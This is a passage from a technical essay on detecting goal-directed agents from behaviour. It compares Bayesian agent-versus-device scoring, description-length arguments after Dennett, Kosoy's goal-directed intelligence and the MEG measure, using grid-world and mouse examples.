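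new weight = t/(t + 1) × posterior weight + 1/(t + 1) × 1/4

Here *t* is the number of moves so far. Even a goal that looked very unlikely keeps a little weight, which can grow quickly if the triangle turns towards it.

*Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) explains an older method that redistributes the same share α at every step. The penalty for allowing for changes that never happen grows in proportion to the length of the path, reaching 10.5 nats after 100 steps with α = 0.1. With a shrinking share, the factors ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on multiply to 1/(T + 1) after T steps, so the penalty after 100 steps is only ln 101, or 4.6 nats. The penalty for a change of goal at step 20 is about ln 21 + ln 4, or 4.4 nats. Allowing for a change on the fifth path improved the agent's score by almost 62.

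The integral that averages over ε doesn't combine well with changing goals, so Orseau and colleagues replaced it here with 50 evenly spaced values of ε. They applied the switching prior only to this path and report that it makes little difference on the others. A more serious problem is that their devices could not switch, though a machine might also follow one table for a while and then another. Neuroscientists already use models like this. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, describe methods that divide an animal's movements into segments and give each segment its own rule for continuing the motion, without any goals. They argue that these models suit actions lasting a few seconds, such as grooming or sniffing, and that models with goals suit longer stretches better. An observer could test this by letting both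 classes switch.

The 1/(t + 1) rule also leaves out the causes of real changes of goal. In one much-studied experiment, ten thirsty mice spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 positions, where they could get water at one place at most once every 90 seconds. Ke and colleagues made the chance of a change depend on where the mouse was. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) makes it depend on everything the mouse has done, using a small neural network that keeps a running summary. On data held back from training, this model's log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model. These are evidently averages per step, so over a 500-step record the difference is about 40 nats.

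Using the model, Sheng and colleagues found three intentions, which they call water, home and explore. Under "explore", the preferred moves have no dominant target and the model's estimates of them are less certain. This intention may just cover whatever the other two fail to predict. Neither group compared its model with a device, so their results assume that a mouse has goals and are evidence about how many it has and when they change.

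### The strength of the device class

An agent model can win the comparison because it fits the path well or because the alternative models are poor. Suppose the triangle moves up ten times and reaches a balloon directly above where it started. The matching goal contributes 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44 to the agent score. The device score is 1/4 × 1/165 × 1/4 = 1/2,640, so the odds are 60 to 1 for an agent. The rule "keep moving in the same direction" describes the path just as well as the goal does, but the device class includes it only as one table among many, and the observer has to learn it separately for each context.

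Suppose the observer adds the rule, with an unknown error rate, directly to the device class. The rule gives the path a probability of 1/4 × 1/10 = 1/40. If the observer gives the rule half the device class's prior weight, the odds for an agent drop from 60:1 to less than 2:1.

If the device class is weak enough, almost any orderly behaviour looks like an agent's. Xu and Rivera (2024) met the same problem with a related score in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Their score measures how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising for a randomly chosen reward function than from choosing a policy at random. They concede that random policies are a very poor baseline for highly coherent ones, because the two are too easy to tell apart, and propose a series of intermediate baselines. They also call Orseau and colleagues' mixture of devices more elegant than their own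 random policies.

In the triangle experiment, the agent models also had much more information, since they used the triangle's position and a complete map, while the device models used only the last move and the cell ahead. An observer could correct this imbalance by giving the device models a table with one entry for each position in the grid. The table doesn't help on a single direct walk, because the triangle never visits the same cell twice, so every move has probability 1/4.

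Repetition can erase the agent model's lead. Suppose someone keeps returning the triangle to its starting point, and it always goes up five times and then right five times. After 20 trips, the device score is 74.8 nats and the agent score is 76.0, which puts the device model ahead. The agent model still splits its probability between up and right for the first five moves of each trip, while the device table records that this triangle always goes up first. A person's daily walk to work would produce the same result. The observer could restore the agent's lead by adding habits to the agent model, but that would make the model more complicated.

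### The list of goals

Each extra candidate goal reduces the prior weight of all the others. If any cell in a 16 × 16 grid could be the goal in the ten-step example, the matching goal's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/256, and its contribution falls to 1/90,112. This nearly equals the device score of 1/89,600, so this goal's 64 to 1 lead disappears even though the triangle's behaviour is the same.

A short list of candidate goals causes the opposite problem, because the agent's goal may not be on it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot carrying a cup. A person pushes the arm down to keep the cup close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate goals involves the distance to the table, so the push looks like noise. In a comparison with devices, behaviour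 like this would count against the agent class even though the person has a clear goal.

When goals can change, the observer must also decide how many goals a single system may have. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) compares models of mice with different numbers of goals by how well they predict new data and by a score that penalises extra parameters. Sheng and colleagues chose three goals for the labyrinth because adding more improved the predictions only slightly.

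### The model of mistakes

The average over every ε from 0 to 1 includes an agent with ε = 1, which never makes a best move and so consistently avoids its supposed goal. In the ten-step example, every move takes the triangle farther from a balloon down and to the left of the start, but that balloon would still contribute 1/4 × (1/2)¹⁰ × 1/11, which is 1/32 of what the matching balloon contributes.

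This hardly matters with four balloons, but it can dominate the result with 256 possible goals. If the balloon is in the top right corner of the grid, the 100 cells below and to the left of the start together contribute about three times as much as the balloon. Most of the evidence for an agent would then come from goals the triangle was moving away from. The observer can prevent this by allowing only error rates below ½. This also doubles the matching goal's contribution, because the prior no longer covers error rates that the path rules out.

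Another limitation of ε-greedy policies is that they give a move almost as good as the best one the same probability as a disastrous one. The usual alternative is a *Boltzmann-rational* policy, in which the probability of a move is proportional to exp(β × V(move)). With β = 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. Suppose two moves have values of 0.90 and 0.89 and the other two have values of 0.10. With β = 10, the probabilities of the first two are about 0.52 and 0.47, and each of the others has a probability below 0.0002.

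This seems more realistic for a chess player, who overlooks subtle differences more often than obvious blunders, but it can work badly in a maze. With γ = 0.9, a triangle next to a balloon can get 1 by moving onto it or 0.81 by moving away first. If β = 10, it is 6.7 times as likely to move onto the balloon as to move in the opposite direction. At a distance of 30 steps, the discounted values are 0.047 and 0.038, and the triangle is only 1.09 times as likely to move toward the balloon as away from it. The model therefore predicts that the triangle wanders almost at random until it gets close. An ε-greedy agent is equally accurate at any distance, so it fits the direct walk to the magenta balloon much better.

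Most research on error models is about inferring which goal an agent has. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most methods assume perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality or a related rule that favours keeping actions varied. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), inferences that assume perfect optimality aren't robust to any departure from it, while those that assume Boltzmann rationality are robust to many kinds of departure. But this robustness is limited, since Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred goal.

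*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who looks no more than four steps ahead goes to the bottom because they don't see the reward at the top. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. For agent detection, a wrong goal would be acceptable if it still predicted the path well. But a short-sighted agent may fit every goal on the list badly, and the odds would then favor a device.

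### What the agent knows

In the triangle experiment, the planner always had the correct map. Orseau and colleagues' general formulas also cover an agent that is uncertain about its surroundings and updates its beliefs as it goes, but they did not test this case. It could matter on the inefficient route to the blue balloon, where a triangle that knew the maze must have made at least 15 mistakes, but one that didn't might have been exploring sensibly and made none.

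An observer can account for unknown beliefs by averaging over possible maps as well as possible goals. This scores ignorant agents more fairly, but it also spreads the agent class's prior over many more combinations, as the longer list of goals did. Current research often avoids the problem by simplifying the surroundings. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a system to infer beliefs, desires and goals from paths, but still assumes that agents follow nearly shortest routes, keep fixed beliefs and have one goal per episode. A simulator supplies the true beliefs, so the inferred ones can be checked against them. The paper does not claim that behaviour alone would reveal what an agent believes.

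### When neither explanation fits

The formula for the posterior covers only two possibilities, an agent and a device, so their probabilities always add up to one, even if both models predict badly. For the triangle that moved at random, Orseau and colleagues got 0.92 for a device and 0.08 for an agent.

The device models don't explain the random path, despite their probability of 0.92. Guessing uniformly among the four possible moves at each of the 100 steps would give a log loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.63 nats, which is lower than either class achieved. Calling random motion a device is still defensible, since a random number generator has no goals.

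Both classes predict worse than guessing because they spread much of their prior over orderly behaviour that didn't occur. The device class includes a table with probability 1/4 for every move, but the observer has to learn this separately for each of the eight contexts that came up. The agent class fits poorly because someone moving at random makes a best move a quarter of the time where there is one best move and half the time where there are two, and no single ε fits both. The device's lead of 2.47 nats comes from these details of how Orseau and colleagues built the classes.

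An observer can fix this case by adding uniform guessing as a third explanation. With a prior of 1/3 each, guessing gets a posterior of about 95%, the device less than 5% and the agent about 0.4%. Reporting how each class compares with guessing also helps. On the inefficient route, for example, guessing would have a log loss of 91.50 nats, so the device models predicted the route better than guessing, though worse than the agent models.

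Uniform guessing only fits pure noise. A triangle that traced out letters of the alphabet wouldn't be seeking balloons, reacting to the cell ahead, or moving at random, so none of these models would be right. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) explains that when every model is wrong, the posterior eventually concentrates on whichever is closest to the truth, and that with little data the choice of prior affects the result. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018), which examines evolutionary trees inferred from molecular data, shows that even when models are almost equally wrong, Bayesian selection tends to support one of them with high confidence and reject the others.

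Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) show how misleading this can be in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*. In a well-known comparison of nine models of the economy, one had a posterior of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. Some model exceeded 0.99 in 35% of the samples, but which model did so varied among five. Their mathematical analysis of linear regression shows that overconfidence is likely when the models approximate the data in very different ways, when they are flexible in ways they don't share, and when they underestimate how variable the data are. Agent and device models clearly meet at least the first two conditions. The goal-switching path's lead of 34 nats implies odds of about 700 trillion to 1, but one walk through a maze doesn't justify that much confidence. Scoring several walks by the same system would better show how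 stable the result is.

To detect when no goal on the list fits, Bobu and colleagues have their robot infer β in the Boltzmann model together with the goal, instead of fixing β in advance. If some goal explains what the person does, a high β fits best. If β stays low for every goal, the robot gives the person's input less influence. An observer could likewise treat a low β as a warning that the agent class is missing something, before concluding that the system is a device. The warning can fail when the list of goals is long, because some goal will usually fit a single action with only a little noise. Bobu and colleagues suggest collecting many more inputs, since each may fit some goal but eventually no single goal will fit them all.

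## Scoring by description length

The odds in the triangle experiment depended on two lists that Orseau and colleagues drew up in advance, one of balloons and one of tables. Description length allows a broader comparison because the observer can count the bits in any description. The difficulty is deciding what the observer may take for granted before counting.

### Patterns that beat the bit map

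Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used compression to explain what makes a pattern real. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to form five black bars, and adding more random noise to some frames than to others. One way to send a frame to someone is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the *bit map*. If there is little noise, it is shorter to send the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it. Dennett's test is that a pattern exists in the data if some description is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find it. In the noisiest frame, nobody can see the bars, and listing the exceptions takes at least as many bits as the rule saves, so the frame fails the test even though Dennett knew how he had made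 it.

How much noise an observer can tolerate and still detect a pattern depends on how the observer encodes the exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes 9.8 bits, so a plain list is longer than the bit map once there are about 92 exceptions, or 10% noise. Two of Dennett's frames have 25% noise, so an observer who tried only the plain list would miss the bars in them, even though they are still easy to see. A better code treats every dot as having a 25% chance of being wrong, which takes 0.81 bits per dot, or about 730 bits for the frame. This makes the description about 170 bits shorter than the bit map, less the few bits needed to describe the bars.

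Dennett argues that giving each frame a name and sending only the name, such as "F", would not shorten the message, because the scheme has to work for any frame that might turn up, and names for all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames would need 900 bits each. For the same reason, an observer has to count the bits needed to pick one device table out of 4²⁴.

Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagined Jones, who bets on the bars and accepts a high error rate, and Brown, who has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown predicts better but has to work harder. Both get rich, so Dennett counted both patterns as real and said the choice between them depends on the observer's purposes. Description length can partly settle that choice. Suppose Jones is wrong about 25% of the dots and Brown about 5%, so that they need 0.81 and 0.29 bits per dot. If Brown's rule takes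 200 more bits to state, his total description becomes shorter than Jones's after about 380 dots. But this comparison leaves out the effort of calculating each prediction, and the main argument for Jones's pattern was that it takes less effort to use.

Dennett thought that two interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires might predict equally well overall but disagree about particular decisions, with no deeper fact to show which is right. Detecting an agent does not require choosing between them, since both are agent models.

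### Chess in the Game of Life

Dennett's other main case is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. Some configurations travel across the grid. The simplest, the glider, has five cells and moves diagonally, and other configurations can destroy gliders that run into them. One could build a universal computer from such parts, and therefore a chess program that plays against itself. The construction would take about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide if each cell were a millimetre across.

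An observer who recognises the chess program can predict what happens next by working out the best move, which is far easier than updating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. The prediction can be wrong if the program plays badly or stray debris breaks the machine.

The observer mostly saves computation here. They can state the rule of the game in a couple of sentences and, if they know the starting configuration, use it to predict every cell perfectly. This mechanical description is short but takes a very long time to use, so a criterion that counts only bits would leave out most of the advantage Dennett had in mind.

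The chess description also needs a dictionary to interpret clusters of cells as moves. In *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Tyler Millhouse argues that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complicated the interpretation it requires, according to a summary by the Santa Fe Institute. One of his examples is the team that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that appeared to track social reasoning. Someone could match a candle's flickers to a grandmaster's moves, but the dictionary would be about as long as the record of the game, whereas a single dictionary works for every game the Life machine plays. In both cases, the observer should add the dictionary's length to that of the agent model.

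Millhouse also questions what a high-level model compresses. Dennett treated such models as compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behaviour. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' practice complicates this reading and undermines the usual justification for real patterns. The chess model suggests why this reading may be a problem, since nobody could recover the 10¹³ cells from it. For agent detection, the observer can avoid this difficulty by first fixing the outputs, such as chess moves, and requiring both models to account for them.

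### One record or a whole process

Dennett's test applies to a single set of data. Cosma Shalizi points out, in his Bactra Review piece on Dennett's collection *Brainchildren*, that it is easier to reproduce the statistics of a process. Tossing a coin models the process behind a record of 900 coin tosses, even though the record itself can't be compressed. Similarly, a good rock-paper-scissors player's moves look like noise, but the policy of choosing each option a third of the time has a very short description. Scoring the policy therefore gives a much smaller total than scoring the record. The comparison between agent and device changes little, though, because both models need the same 1.58 bits to encode each random move.

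Shalizi and James Crutchfield also proved that, among the models that predict a process as well as its past allows, the smallest is unique, apart from cases with probability zero. This model groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions. It contains no goal, so it is a device model, and a strong competitor to any agent model.

### Endless ways to separate pattern from noise

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that any data can be written as any pattern plus whatever is left over. For example, oceanographers split measurements of sea level in different ways depending on which effect they are studying, and treat the other effects as noise. The Earth's rotation makes the sea about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, uneven gravity makes it some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and tides, winds and currents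 cause smaller differences.

McAllister argues that economy of description can't show which patterns reflect real structures. Suppose a real cause produces a pattern that gives the shortest description of the data. An experimenter could rearrange the other causes so that a bogus pattern gives the shortest description instead, even though the first cause acts as before. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

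This objection is serious for a theory of what exists, but weaker against choosing between two models, since McAllister accepts that people may prefer one pattern to another for practical reasons. An endless supply of patterns also doesn't make compression easy. There are fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 890 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible 900-dot frames can be shortened by more than ten bits. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, replies differently to critics who invent perverse patterns, arguing that the bare definition was never supposed to sort good examples from bad ones.

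In practice, the shortest description can still get the causes wrong. If a strong wind blows the triangle around its grid, a model of the wind may give the shortest account of the triangle's path, even though the triangle is trying to reach a balloon the whole time. Recording the same system under different disturbances would help tell the two causes apart.

### When a goal is shorter than a table

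Suppose a system moves around a grid of N cells and always makes the same move in a given cell. A table of its moves takes 2 bits per cell, so 2N bits in total. If the moves all lead towards one cell by a shortest route, the observer can name that cell in log₂ N bits and add a planner, which takes a further *c* bits. Assume that the observer already knows the map. The agent description is shorter when

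2N > log₂ N + c

With c = 150, the two descriptions are almost equally long at 78 cells, where the table takes 156 bits and the agent description takes 156.3. With more cells, the agent description is shorter. In a 16 × 16 grid, it takes 158 bits, compared with 512 for the table.

| Length of the planner, *c* | Smallest grid where the agent description is shorter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 505 cells |
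| 150 bits | 79 cells |
| 20 bits | 12 cells |
| 0 bits | any size |

These figures favor the agent description. In open space there are often two equally good moves, and if the system chooses between them arbitrarily, the observer has to record each choice. An extra bit per cell doubles the threshold for c = 150 to about 157 cells. Describing the map at one bit per cell would have the same effect. Each mistake takes more bits to record than an arbitrary choice. If the system makes a wrong move in a tenth of the cells of the 16 × 16 grid, recording where and how it goes wrong takes about 160 bits. The agent description remains shorter until about 31% of the moves are wrong.

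Observing the system in more than one place favors the agent description. In a single maze of 50 cells, the lookup table is shorter, at 100 bits against 156 for the agent description. With two such mazes, the tables take 200 bits and the agent description only 161, because it includes the planner only once. *Goals and short descriptions*, an online forum post, makes this its main point. The goal of leaving a maze describes what to do in mazes of any size, while a lookup table needs a new entry for every new cell.

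Sharing the cost in this way also shows what happens to *c* for an experienced observer. After using the same planner to describe 100 systems, an observer has paid 1.5 bits per system. In the limit the planner costs nothing, because the observer already has it. The standard way to express this is with *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(D), the length of the shortest program that outputs the data D. The conditional version, K(D | T), is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also use T. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, give the example of a speech recording, which takes fewer bits to encode for someone who already has a library of speech statistics. For an observer whose library contains a planner,

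K(policy | planner, map) ≤ log₂ N + a few bits

People presumably have something like a planner, since they make plans themselves. Agent descriptions would then be short for them even in small rooms, where a newly built computer with no library would need fewer bits for the table. Device models are similarly shorter for an engineer who knows many standard mechanisms.

Suñé and Martínez also propose a test for redundant patterns. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is a shorter pattern P such that, for anyone who has P, adding Q doesn't shorten the description of the data:

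K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q)

An observer can replace the table with the goal and planner if the system always takes the planner's preferred move and the grid is large enough. But if the system makes mistakes of its own, the table contains information that the goal lacks, so an observer who wants an exact account has to keep it.

AlphaGo's policy network is a realistic case of this kind. Suppose a network like it has four million weights of 16 bits each, or 64 million bits. The goal of winning at Go takes far fewer bits to describe, but it doesn't predict the network's particular mistakes. Suppose an observer with another strong Go program needs 2 bits per move to encode what the network plays. The weights predict every move exactly, so the agent description is shorter only for the first 32 million moves, or about 320,000 games at 100 moves per player. This assumes that the observer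 already has the other Go program, which may be as large as the network. Without it, the only short planner is an exhaustive search that no computer could finish.

### Short behaviour with no goal

A short description is not enough to show that a system has a goal. A reader of *Goals and short descriptions* objected that always choosing action A is an extremely simple policy but not a goal-directed one. The author agreed, explaining that such a system does nothing to ensure it can keep choosing A if something gets in its way. The author also suggested that a goal concerning only the system's own output may be too local to count.

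Comparing two models handles this case without a further rule, as it did with the broken thermostat, because the supposed goal is no shorter to describe than the mechanical rule. The comparison detects an agent only when the system's behaviour is complicated to describe as a mapping but simple to describe as the pursuit of a goal. Some agents never meet that condition. *Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that a single binary choice cannot be compressed, and that compression depends only on what a system actually does.

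### Why a universal device class contains every agent

So far the device model has been a table, but the comparison changes completely if the observer allows any program as a device. Another reader of *Goals and short descriptions* imagined 50,000 bytes of code that train a billion-byte chess-playing network, using a 100-byte rule that detects checkmate. The reader asked how complex the trained player is, and suggested 50,000 bytes. A single program can train the network and then run it, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores the year of computing that the training takes.

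The same trick works for any goal. "Find the best policy for this goal and follow it" is itself a program, only *c* bits longer than the description of the goal. A device class that contains every program, with weight 2^−ℓ for a program of ℓ bits, therefore contains every agent with a computable planner. If A and D are the probabilities that the agent and device mixtures give the data, then

D ≥ 2^−c × A

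The odds in favour of an agent, A/D, can never exceed 2^c, however long the record and however purposeful the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues describe *c* as the length of an interpreter for agents, and note that this length always limits how much longer an agent's description as a device can be than its description as an agent.

In the 16 × 16 grid, the agent class needs only 8 bits for the goal, because its planner isn't counted. The universal device class needs 158 bits, so the 512-bit table no longer matters. The agent description is 150 bits shorter, and the difference would be the same in a grid of a million cells. A 150-bit difference gives enormous odds in favor of the agent, but its size depends on the programming language the observer chose for measuring length. In a language with a built-in planner, the difference would almost disappear.

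A similar limit applies in the other direction. An observer can describe any deterministic program as an agent whose goal is to do what the program dictates, which adds another constant to the description length. Apart from a small adjustment for the agent's error rate, the odds for every system therefore lie within a range fixed by the language.

### Charging for computing time

One fix is to penalize running time as well as length. Orseau and colleagues suggest the *speed prior*, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to produce the data. In a simple version, the penalty for a program of ℓ bits that runs for *t* steps is ℓ + log₂ t bits. A device that contains a hidden planner is then penalized for the time it spends planning. For example, checking every sequence of 20 moves with four options at each step involves 4²⁰ sequences, which adds 40 bits.

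This penalty is mild because it is logarithmic. A planner that works outwards from the goal can solve the 16 × 16 maze in a few thousand steps, which add about 12 bits. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Under simplified rules that let a program deal with each position once, solving the game by brute force would add about 570 bits, although no computer could ever do it. That is still far less than the 64 million bits of weights. The speed prior weakens the limit on the odds, as Orseau and colleagues say, but doesn't remove it.

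The time penalty also overcorrects. Orseau and colleagues penalize devices for every computation step but don't penalize agent models for planning. Since an observer can rewrite any device as an agent with a suitable goal, a slow device scores better when described as an agent, and everything may end up looking like one. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal of ℓ(u) bits a prior of 2^−2ℓ(u) instead of 2^−ℓ(u), which doubles the goal's penalty in bits.

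The effect is easy to work out. A real agent now costs 2ℓ(u) bits in the agent class, and ℓ(u) + c + log₂ t bits as a device with a hidden planner. The agent class therefore wins only if

ℓ(u) < c + log₂ t

The goal must take fewer bits than the planner and its running time combined. An 8-bit goal passes easily, but a person whose goals took thousands of bits to state would probably fail with a 150-bit planner, even if those goals explained everything the person did. Orseau and colleagues offer the doubling only as an example, and their experiments use hand-built classes that avoid the problem.

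### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that considers how hard it is to do as well as the system does. She supposes that the system has a utility function U and a prior ζ, which represents its beliefs about its surroundings. There is also a default prior ζ₀, which gives simpler surroundings more weight. A policy π then has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if there are some U and ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility under ζ satisfies

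C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

Here C combines the length of a program with the time and memory needed to prepare the policy and to run it, which correspond roughly to training and using a neural network. Kosoy takes logarithms of the times, so that a brute-force search over *n* bits adds about as much to C as writing those *n* bits into the program. The term D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) is the penalty for the system's beliefs. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

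Suppose the goal takes 8 bits to describe, the beliefs take 20, and the shortest policy that achieves as much takes 500. Then g is 500 − (8 + 20) = 472. Making a policy needlessly complicated doesn't raise g, because g is calculated from the shortest policy that does as well.

A contrived goal fails this test. Since π always does as well as itself, the condition has to hold for π′ = π, which gives

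g ≤ C(π) − C(U) − D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ)

If U rewards the system only for doing exactly what π prescribes, U has to contain a description of π. C(U) is then about equal to C(π), so g can't be much above zero. A policy of always choosing A also scores about zero, because C(π) is so small.

The formula as Kosoy wrote it seems to allow cheating by hiding the policy in the prior, though she says this is impossible. Suppose the policy is an arbitrary lookup table, and imagine a world where any departure from it leads to disaster. Following the table is then the best way to pursue the simple goal of avoiding disaster. If the system's beliefs give this world half the weight and ζ₀ the other half, the divergence is at most 1 bit, however complicated the table is. Giving the disaster world 99.9% of the weight raises this limit to only about 10 bits. A long, arbitrary table could therefore get a high score. Swapping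 the two priors in the divergence would close this gap, because the score would then count the bits needed to describe the disaster world, including the table.

Kosoy at first thought that any such measure had to count computing time. If the goal and beliefs are both computable and the planner is too, "the best policy for U under ζ" is again a short program, and the interpreter constant returns. She then found that a version based on length alone can work:

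K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

In this unbounded version, ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which covers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The prior is uncomputable even though each environment in it is computable, so the best policy may have no program. If no computable policy does as well as π, then g is infinite, and Kosoy calls π perfectly goal-directed. Such a policy is uncomputable, so no machine could follow it.

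She states that the unbounded measure changes by at most a constant when the observer switches to another universal computer, whereas an older intelligence measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter depends heavily on that choice. She thinks it is possible to prove that high scores are rare among policies drawn at random by any computable process. For the bounded version, she conjectures that the average score of randomly drawn policies is limited by the complexity of the process that draws them. She also conjectured that policies with high enough scores have well-defined beliefs and goals, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that preferences can't be inferred from behaviour alone. She later wrote that her formal statement of this was probably false, though another version might hold. How much computation it takes to evaluate g is an open question, so an observer can't yet apply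 the measure to a real system.

Kosoy relates g to a measure proposed in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which counts how many possible outcomes rank at least as high in a system's preferences as the outcome it achieved. If 1 in 1,024 outcomes do, a random choice would do as well once in 1,024 tries, which is 10 bits of optimisation power. If the outcomes are policies and each has a weight of 2^−C, the policies that do at least as well as π have a total weight of roughly 2^−C(π*), where π* is the one with the lowest C. The optimisation power is then about C(π*) bits, and subtracting the description length of the goal and beliefs gives g. Yudkowsky's measure takes the preferences as given, and the subtraction prevents an observer from choosing them to fit the system's behaviour.

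### The view that agents can't have short descriptions

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from compression. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) reports a definition of agency that excludes anything whose behaviour fits a short formula. The definition requires the Kolmogorov complexity of an agent's history to grow in proportion to time. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) argues that a genuinely autonomous system is unpredictable from outside, because some questions about its future are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case.

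Azadi's argument runs through *computational irreducibility*, the idea that there is no faster way to predict a process than to run it. For a process P with input *i*, he requires

K(P(i) | i) ≥ running time of P on i − constant

This confuses description length with running time. Running P on the input produces the output, so the left side is never more than the length of P plus a constant. The right side grows with the running time, so a fixed program can't meet the definition if its running time keeps growing.

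His theorem that autonomous agents with arbitrary goals must be universal computers also has a gap. Its proof assumes that a system with some internal rule for generating actions can have any rule the proof needs. A washing machine with a timer has internal states, acts partly on its own schedule, and senses and changes its surroundings, but it can't run arbitrary programs.

Agents could have short descriptions even if they raise undecidable questions. The rule of the Game of Life fits in a couple of sentences, but no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour, because people can build universal computers in it. An observer could still predict the next chess move of Dennett's machine.

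Kapelko notices a paradox in combining this view with the view of agents as optimisers, since an ideal optimiser would be predictable and so not an agent. He resolves it by treating an agent as its accumulated experience, all of which an observer would need to predict its actions. The agent and device models already allow for this, because they predict each output from the inputs and outputs before it. For example, a taxi driver's turns over a year form a long, irregular record because passengers ask for different places and roads close without warning. An observer who also knows the requests and closures can predict most of the turns by assuming that the driver's goal is to get each passenger to their destination.

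## Measuring how much a supposed goal improves prediction

Bayesian odds and description lengths both depend on which mechanisms the observer considers as alternatives to an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues avoid that choice by measuring how much better a supposed goal predicts a system's policy than assuming every available action is equally likely. They call this score *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

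### The most random way to succeed

To predict behavior from a goal, the observer has to assume something about how well the system pursues it. Orseau and colleagues use an error rate. For each level of success that some policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it. They measure randomness by *entropy*, the average of −ln *p* over the actions a policy takes, where *p* is the probability of the action. Taking the most random policy keeps the observer from assuming any habit that the goal doesn't require.

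The paper's example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, each with probability ½. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, so a mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A mouse that always succeeds when the cheese is on the right, but only 60% of the time when it is on the left, has the same expected utility. Its policy has an average entropy of 0.34 nats, whereas succeeding 80% of the time on both sides has an entropy of 0.50 nats. The 80% policy represents the goal at this level of success because its entropy is higher.

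From all these policies, one for each level, the observer picks the one that best predicts what the system does and subtracts the score of uniform guessing:

MEG(π) = max over *m* of E_π [ Σ ( ln m(action | situation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, *m* is one of the maximum entropy policies for the supposed goal, and *n* is the number of actions available at a decision. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that π produces. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the result is

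0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, because the model predicts each move with certainty, while one that moves at random scores 0. These per-choice averages add up over repeated trials. After 20 trials, the mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time has produced an average of 3.9 nats of evidence, which makes the goal model about 47 times as likely as random guessing.

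### Finding the score step by step

For a single choice, the maximum entropy policies are the Boltzmann-rational policies described earlier, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × utility). Each level of success corresponds to one value of β, the rationality parameter. The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time has β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

When a system makes several choices in a row, the model also has to plan ahead. MacDermott and colleagues adapt a method called *soft value iteration*, and their algorithm goes as follows:

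1. Choose a starting value for β.
2. Work backwards from the last step, calculating a value Q for each action in each situation.
3. Turn the values into a policy by making each action's probability proportional to exp(β × Q).
4. Compare the system's average utility with the model's. If the system does better, raise β, and if it does worse, lower it.
5. Repeat from the second step until the two averages match, then calculate the score.

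The value in the second step is

Qₜ(action) = E[ Uₜ + (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Qₜ₊₁(next action)) ]

where Uₜ is the utility received at step *t* and the sum runs over the actions available next. An ordinary planner would use the value of the best next action instead of the logarithm. With a high β the two are almost the same. With a low positive β, the logarithm also gives credit for having several reasonable options, since a policy can then stay random without losing much.

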